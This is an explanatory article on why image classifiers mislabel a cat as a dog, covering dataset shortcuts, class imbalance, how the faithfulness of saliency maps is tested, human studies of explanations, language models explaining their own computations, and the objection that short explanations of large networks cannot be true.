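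Later work complicates this account. Hermann and colleagues regard the bias as inevitable in nonlinear networks, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed which of two features a network preferred, without removing the preference, by changing only its activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its sum. Availability is also hard to define, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists competing definitions, including how simple a boundary the feature needs and how easily a probe can read it before training. In practice, availability also isn't independent of how well a feature predicts the label, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

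Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when more data should help. They treat learning as compression, which minimises the total bits needed to describe a rule and the labels it gets wrong. Suppose a rule based on the sofa is right 90% of the time and a rule based on the animal 99%. Recording the labels then takes about 0.47 bits per photograph with the sofa rule and 0.08 with the animal rule. If the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total is smaller only after about 2,600 photographs. But if every dog in the training set is on a sofa and no cat is, the sofa rule makes no mistakes, and its total will stay smaller however many photographs of the same kind are added.

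### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

People can look for such patterns before training a classifier. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations to find the concepts in a dataset, then sorts them for each class. To decide whether a concept belongs to the class, it covers the image regions that show the concept and measures how far CLIP's score for the class falls. It also keeps only those regions and measures how much of the score remains. Concepts that score high on these two measures are "target" concepts, such as a turtle's shell. The rest are "context", and those that are unusually strong in the class's images count as "bias".

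About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. In MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the program linked dogs with couches and living rooms, and cats with indoor settings in general. A network trained on such pictures could easily learn to treat a couch as stronger evidence for "dog" than for "cat".

ConceptScope is good at finding patterns that researchers already know about. On NICO++, a dataset with deliberately skewed backgrounds, 73% to 74% of the images it retrieved showed the right background, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. On datasets without bias annotations, it found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. That number is harder to interpret, because a concept counts as bias if its strength is more than one standard deviation above the average for the class's context concepts, and most classes will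 have a few such concepts even if someone chose the images carefully. ConceptScope is also limited to what CLIP encodes.

A network may not have learned a pattern just because it is in the data. Choi and colleagues found that 34 classifiers were most accurate on test images with strong target and bias concepts, and least accurate on those with neither. The classifiers may have relied on shortcuts, but unusual pictures could be harder for other reasons. To connect the couches to a wrong label, one would have to show that the network relies on the couch, then retrain it on images where cats and dogs appear on couches equally often.

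### 118 kinds of dog and five kinds of cat

ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes contains 118 breeds of domestic dog, not counting wild species such as the dingo. It has five classes of domestic cat: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. At an average of about 1,280 training photographs per class, this comes to roughly 151,000 photographs of dogs and 6,400 of cats.

This imbalance could contribute to a cat's wrong label in at least two ways. An encoder that has to separate 118 dog breeds will probably develop many features for muzzles, ears and coats, and some of these may respond to cats. The network also has more dog labels to choose from. If it chose at random among the 995 classes that aren't domestic cats, 12% of its answers would be dogs.

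The third way depends on how people group breeds into "cat" and "dog". Suppose the network gives each cat class a probability of 8% and each breed of dog 0.5%. The most probable classes are cats, but the dogs add up to 59% and the cats to 40%, so a program that adds up the probabilities for each animal returns "dog". If someone merged the classes before training, a network could be right about 96% of the time by always answering "dog". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes a similar effect in Waterbirds, where the large number of landbirds itself became a shortcut.

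With the original classes, the network has no such reason to prefer "boxer" to "tabby", because each class has about the same number of photographs. The imbalance also can't explain why this cat got the wrong label when most cats don't, since it was the same for all of them. Networks can confuse cats and dogs even without an imbalance, as Bennett and Min's often did on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of each. Having many dog breeds among the classes could even make the network less likely to mislabel cats, because detailed dog features give it more ways to detect that an animal isn't a dog.

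One could measure the effect by training several networks with only five dog breeds and several others with 113 non-dog classes removed instead, then comparing how often each group labels cats as dogs.

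## Whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

An explanation that attributes a wrong label to a muzzle, a sofa or forty training images may be incorrect. Even a correct explanation may convince nobody, or may not help anyone find the next error. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, plausibility is how convincing readers find it, and usefulness is how much it helps someone do a task, such as predicting or repairing mistakes.

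Each can occur without the other two. Suppose that the shelter from the earlier example photographs its wrinkle-muzzled cats only on Tuesdays.

| Explanation of the label "dog" | Faithful? | Plausible? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printout of every multiplication the network carried out | Yes | No, it gives no recognisable reason | No, nobody can work with it |
| "The cat's folded ears look like a dog's" | No, the encoder has no feature for ears | Yes | No, changing the ears wouldn't change the label |
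| "Someone took the picture on a Tuesday" | No, the network receives only pixels | No | Yes, staff know which labels to check |

The plausibility of an explanation affects how much people trust a network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the paper argues that this increases trust in the network because the mistake seems reasonable. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study with the opposite effect, in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated an image classifier's accuracy. People could therefore think worse of a network after seeing a true but strange explanation than after seeing a false but plausible one.

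### Deletion and insertion

Researchers often test whether a saliency map is faithful by editing the picture. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels back in the same order. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, a good map makes the output fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

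The same test can be run on the worked example, using features instead of pixels. If a ranking puts the muzzle first, the sofa second and the fur last, deleting them in that order changes the margin from 1.55 to −1.90, then −2.60 and finally 0. If the ranking puts the sofa before the muzzle, the margin is still 0.85 after the first deletion. The first ranking rightly does better on the test, since the muzzle adds 3.45 to the margin and the sofa only 0.70.

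Photographs are harder because the program has to put something in place of the pixels it removes. After a few steps, the picture has grey or black holes unlike anything in the training data. The score for "dog" may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the holes disturb the network. A hole can also add evidence, such as a dark patch on the cat's face that resembles a dog's nose. Maps also highlight regions of different shapes, so testing one map may damage the picture more than testing another.

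One remedy is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images too, and train a new network on them so that it learns to classify images with missing pixels. But the new network may learn to use evidence that the old one didn't use, so its behaviour doesn't establish why the old one labelled this cat "dog".

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other weaknesses of such tests. The results depend on how the program alters the features, vary between predicted classes, and can differ between versions of the test. For a wrong label, the test should track the margin rather than a single class score. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes a similar test, which measures how well the highlighted regions separate the two classes in questions such as "Why sports car and not convertible?"

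Another group of tests compares the map with a box that people have drawn around the object. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes the "pointing game", in which a map passes if its highest-scoring point lies inside the box. This is closer to a test of plausibility, because if the network relied on the sofa, a faithful map would highlight the sofa and fail. The boxes also mark the object that the correct label names, so Nguyen and colleagues left misclassified images out of these tests.

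### Networks with a planted cause

Researchers can check an explanation more directly if they already know which features the classifier uses. The LIME paper did this with simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews, which used at most ten words from any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. A deep image classifier is much harder to approximate, and nobody has a list of the features it uses.

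In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a known cause of wrong labels. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds, after adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then added the same signal to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of the labels changed to the class with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

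Next, they compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated pictures, and they treat values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for dog breeds and the text tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
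|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, picture with tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal network, picture with tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, so the first row alone is not enough to show that they work. With plain gradients, the maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag. Some of the similarity may come from dark areas that all these maps share, since the measure compares whole pictures. Even so, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that it had caused the label. The maps did separate the two networks better on the hand X-rays.

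Adebayo and colleagues also looked at pictures without the signal, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know it exists. The maps of the faulty networks gave no clear sign that the networks relied on the tag or the stripes. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a network before release, but it matters less for explaining one wrong label, because the misclassified picture normally contains whatever misled the network. Every saliency method had difficulty with the blurred background, even when it was present. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the researchers tested for them by name, but it also missed the blur.

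The same paper reports a study in which 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been warned that the network might rely on irrelevant signals. For a faulty network, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation. Among people who hadn't been warned, it was 3 whether they saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores.

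*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown signals after all. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. It disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues about what the explanations contain, which is a separate question from whether people notice it.

### Matching the steps as well as the answer

A method can do well on planted causes and still give a false explanation of why a network mislabelled a particular cat. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines what it means for a single explanation to be true of a network. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it leads to the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's.

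Suppose one analyst thinks the cat's broad snout activated the "wrinkled muzzle" feature, while another thinks the stripes on its face did. Both explanations fit a muzzle activation of 1.5, a margin of 1.55 and the label "dog". But without the stripes, the snout feature would need an activation of about 3.2 to produce the 1.5, and its actual activation was only 0.5. The snout explanation matches the output but not the earlier layer's activations, so it is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

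This definition assumes that the network contains a real sequence of steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, because a network can generalise to new data only by developing internal structure. They accept that this structure may sometimes be a memorised answer or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. An explanation of a wrong label may have to describe one of these.

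### Choosing between rival explanations

Most explanations are sentences, which don't imply an exact activation for every layer. Even detailed ones can conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the authors mention two studies of the same algorithmic task that reached seemingly valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other. To help researchers choose in such cases, they collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These are the ones that matter most here:

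- Accuracy is P(data so far | E), the probability that explanation E gives to the observations people used to find it.
- Fruitfulness is P(new data | E), the same probability for observations that people make later.
- Co-explanation measures how much more probable E makes several observations together than it would if they were unrelated. It is log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …)].
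- Simplicity can mean assuming few things, having a short description, or needing only a short program to generate the explanation.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

An explanation must also be falsifiable and give a chain of causes to qualify as mechanistic at all.

Suppose two people at the shelter have ten photographs of cats with striped faces, all on sofas and all labelled "dog". One thinks the network treats the stripes as wrinkles, and the other thinks the sofas cause the error. They edit the sofa out of every picture, and all ten labels stay "dog". Suppose each of these results had a probability of 0.9 under the stripe explanation and 0.1 under the sofa explanation. The accuracy of the stripe explanation is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the accuracy of the sofa explanation is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. As logarithms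 to base 2, these are about −1.5 and −33.2.

The second person could defend the sofa explanation by adding an excuse for each picture, such as a leftover cushion or a shadow shaped like an armrest. If the excuses raised each probability to 0.9, the logarithm would improve by 31.7. But if each excuse takes 10 bits to describe, complexity would rise by 100 bits. Dropping any one excuse would improve the total by 6.8, so the explanation with excuses is easy to vary.

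New photographs would test each explanation's fruitfulness. For cats with striped faces on a lawn, the stripe explanation predicts "dog" and the sofa explanation predicts "cat". The Tuesday rule would predict labels well on new photographs only until the schedule changed. The stripe explanation also does better on co-explanation, because the claim that wrinkles count as evidence for "dog" applies to both these cats and the shelter's wrinkle-muzzled breed.

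The sofa explanation is simpler, however, since "sofas go with dogs" is shorter than an account of stripes, wrinkles and muzzles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that the virtues can conflict, and recommend looking for the best available trade-offs. They also say that how to measure simplicity for explanations of neural networks is an open question. Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. It would be easy to give a favourite explanation 0.9 after seeing the results, so people should write down the predictions first.

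Compact Proofs, a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, avoids invented probabilities. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee from a shorter computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks this way. A guarantee about overall accuracy also would not explain why the network mislabeled a particular cat.

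### What people did with explanations

The LIME paper includes an early and well-known human study. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. The classifier got two wrong, labelling a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

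| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Snow is also especially easy to identify as the cause from a highlighted region, because it fills a separate part of the picture and has an obvious name. Wrinkles on a cat's face would be harder to recognise as the cause.

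Shen and Huang tested whether saliency maps help people understand ordinary errors. They showed crowd workers a misclassified ImageNet picture and its correct label, and asked which of five other labels the network had given. Some workers also saw five maps from three methods. In the first experiment, workers with maps chose correctly 73% of the time, and workers without maps 81%. The second experiment used the same 200 pictures for both groups and kept the groups separate; workers with maps chose correctly 63% of the time, and workers without maps 73%.

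The harm was concentrated in two kinds of error. When the network had apparently confused things that look alike, maps lowered people's accuracy in the second experiment from 84% to 66%. When it had apparently used the surroundings, maps lowered their accuracy from 59% to 41%. The task favoured people without maps because the four incorrect options were random ImageNet labels. For a cat labelled "boxer", anyone could rule out "teapot" and "minibus" by looking at the cat. Maps might still help with harder choices, but the result shows that adding them can distract people from evidence they already have.

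Nguyen and colleagues gave people the more practical task of deciding whether a network's label was right. In the main study, 320 people without special expertise saw a picture, the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and doesn't use the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

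| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the most important pixels | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and the eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar training images did significantly better than Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did no better than the map that ignored the classifier. So a heatmap may help people by drawing their attention to the object, even if they learn nothing about the network from it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the training images or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. People who can't tell two breeds apart may find three similar dogs convincing even when the label is wrong.

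These averages include adversarial images. Two thirds of the pictures in the pool had wrong labels, so anyone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67% if all kinds appeared equally often. Results were better on ordinary ImageNet pictures, weighted by how common each kind is. A simple rule that accepts a label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. On ordinary pictures of dogs, people did worse than the rule, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

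*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), a later study, suggests that the choice of training images matters. It compared ordinary nearest neighbours with examples that a program selects using features, and asked people to rate how correct the network's labels were. With the selected examples, people were somewhat better at noticing errors and no more suspicious of correct labels. Wrong labels received an average rating of 2.49 with the selected examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours, while correct labels received about 4.3 in both groups.

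None of these studies controlled how faithful the explanations were. Baer and colleagues controlled this by simulating both the data and the AI. Their 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with a planted peak or valley that determined its class. A heatmap highlighted either exactly the right stretch of the curve or one that overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

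| Overlap with the true cause | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness helped, since participants were significantly less accurate at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully faithful heatmaps, many participants scored close to chance, and most could not name the pattern. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong rule, so people can predict a network's behaviour without understanding it. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully faithful, so asking people whether they understand a less faithful explanation is a poor test of whether they do.

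The abstract curves kept people from relying on what they know about cats and dogs, which makes the experiment cleaner, but the percentages may not carry over to photographs. People may also read too much into a saliency map of a familiar picture. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that users infer more from saliency explanations than the explanations support.

### Asking the model itself

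An ordinary image classifier returns only a label, but a language model that accepts pictures can label a cat "dog" and then answer a question about why. Its answer may be plausible without being faithful. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training can make such answers more accurate. They used text-only models and three kinds of question:

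1. What kinds of input activate a given direction inside the model?
2. How would the answer change if someone replaced certain activations with those from another sentence?
3. How would the answer change if someone removed part of the input?

For each question, the researchers first obtained an answer with outside methods, such as activation patching. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these answers, and compared it with a different model that had the same training. For the third question, the input was a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". A prediction counted as exactly right only if it gave both whether the answer would change and what it would change to. These are the percentages for predictions about Qwen3-8B:

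| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint did in about half. Asking this model why it gave an answer is therefore unreliable, at least for this kind of cause.

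Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, meaning that they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can. They did have this advantage in these tests, but it need not come from anything like introspection. A copy of Qwen would tend to answer the multiple-choice question as the original does, so it could predict the effect of a hint by working through the question with and without it. On the first kind of question, having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. Close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as a trained copy of it did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1 compared with 76.2. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its activations with those of the smaller one.

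These explanations can also be wrong because the training answers come from other interpretability methods, and a model can learn those methods' mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. If a model attributes the label "dog" to the sofa, someone can remove the sofa from the image and run the model again to see whether the label changes.

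### The edge-case objection

Some researchers doubt that short explanations of large networks can be true at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue as follows:

1. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can grasp has to fit into roughly a paragraph.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller.
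4. So a short explanation has to leave most of the model out. It keeps the general patterns and loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
5. Rare cases are often where the risks lie.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. The psychologist Bob Rehder warns that looking for explanations leads people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

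Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument by listing disappointing results, including saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's layers. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many units instead of single units and circuits. This partly overlaps with the methods in dispute, since concept directions are also patterns across many units.

The objection is especially relevant to wrong labels, which are often exceptions to what the network usually does. The circuits that reproduced a language model's correct answers but missed most of its errors are an example of the problem Hendrycks and Hiscott describe.

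The best reply to Hinton is that explaining one label doesn't require compressing the whole network. His point is about a rule that would work for every image. To explain why the network labeled this cat "dog" rather than "cat", we only need to find what made the difference in this picture. A network may contain a million exceptions, but most have no effect on any given photograph. The explanation can also be specific to one exception, such as "the network treats these stripes as wrinkles".

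This reply works only if a few causes made most of the difference. Some errors may result from hundreds of slight influences with no common description, but researchers can check this for each error with activation patching. In the earlier pair of photographs of the same cat, the margins differed by 2.30. If copying only the activations named in the explanation lowered the margin by 2.1, the short explanation would cover nearly all of the difference. Even a convincing explanation would have missed most of the cause if the margin fell by only 0.3.
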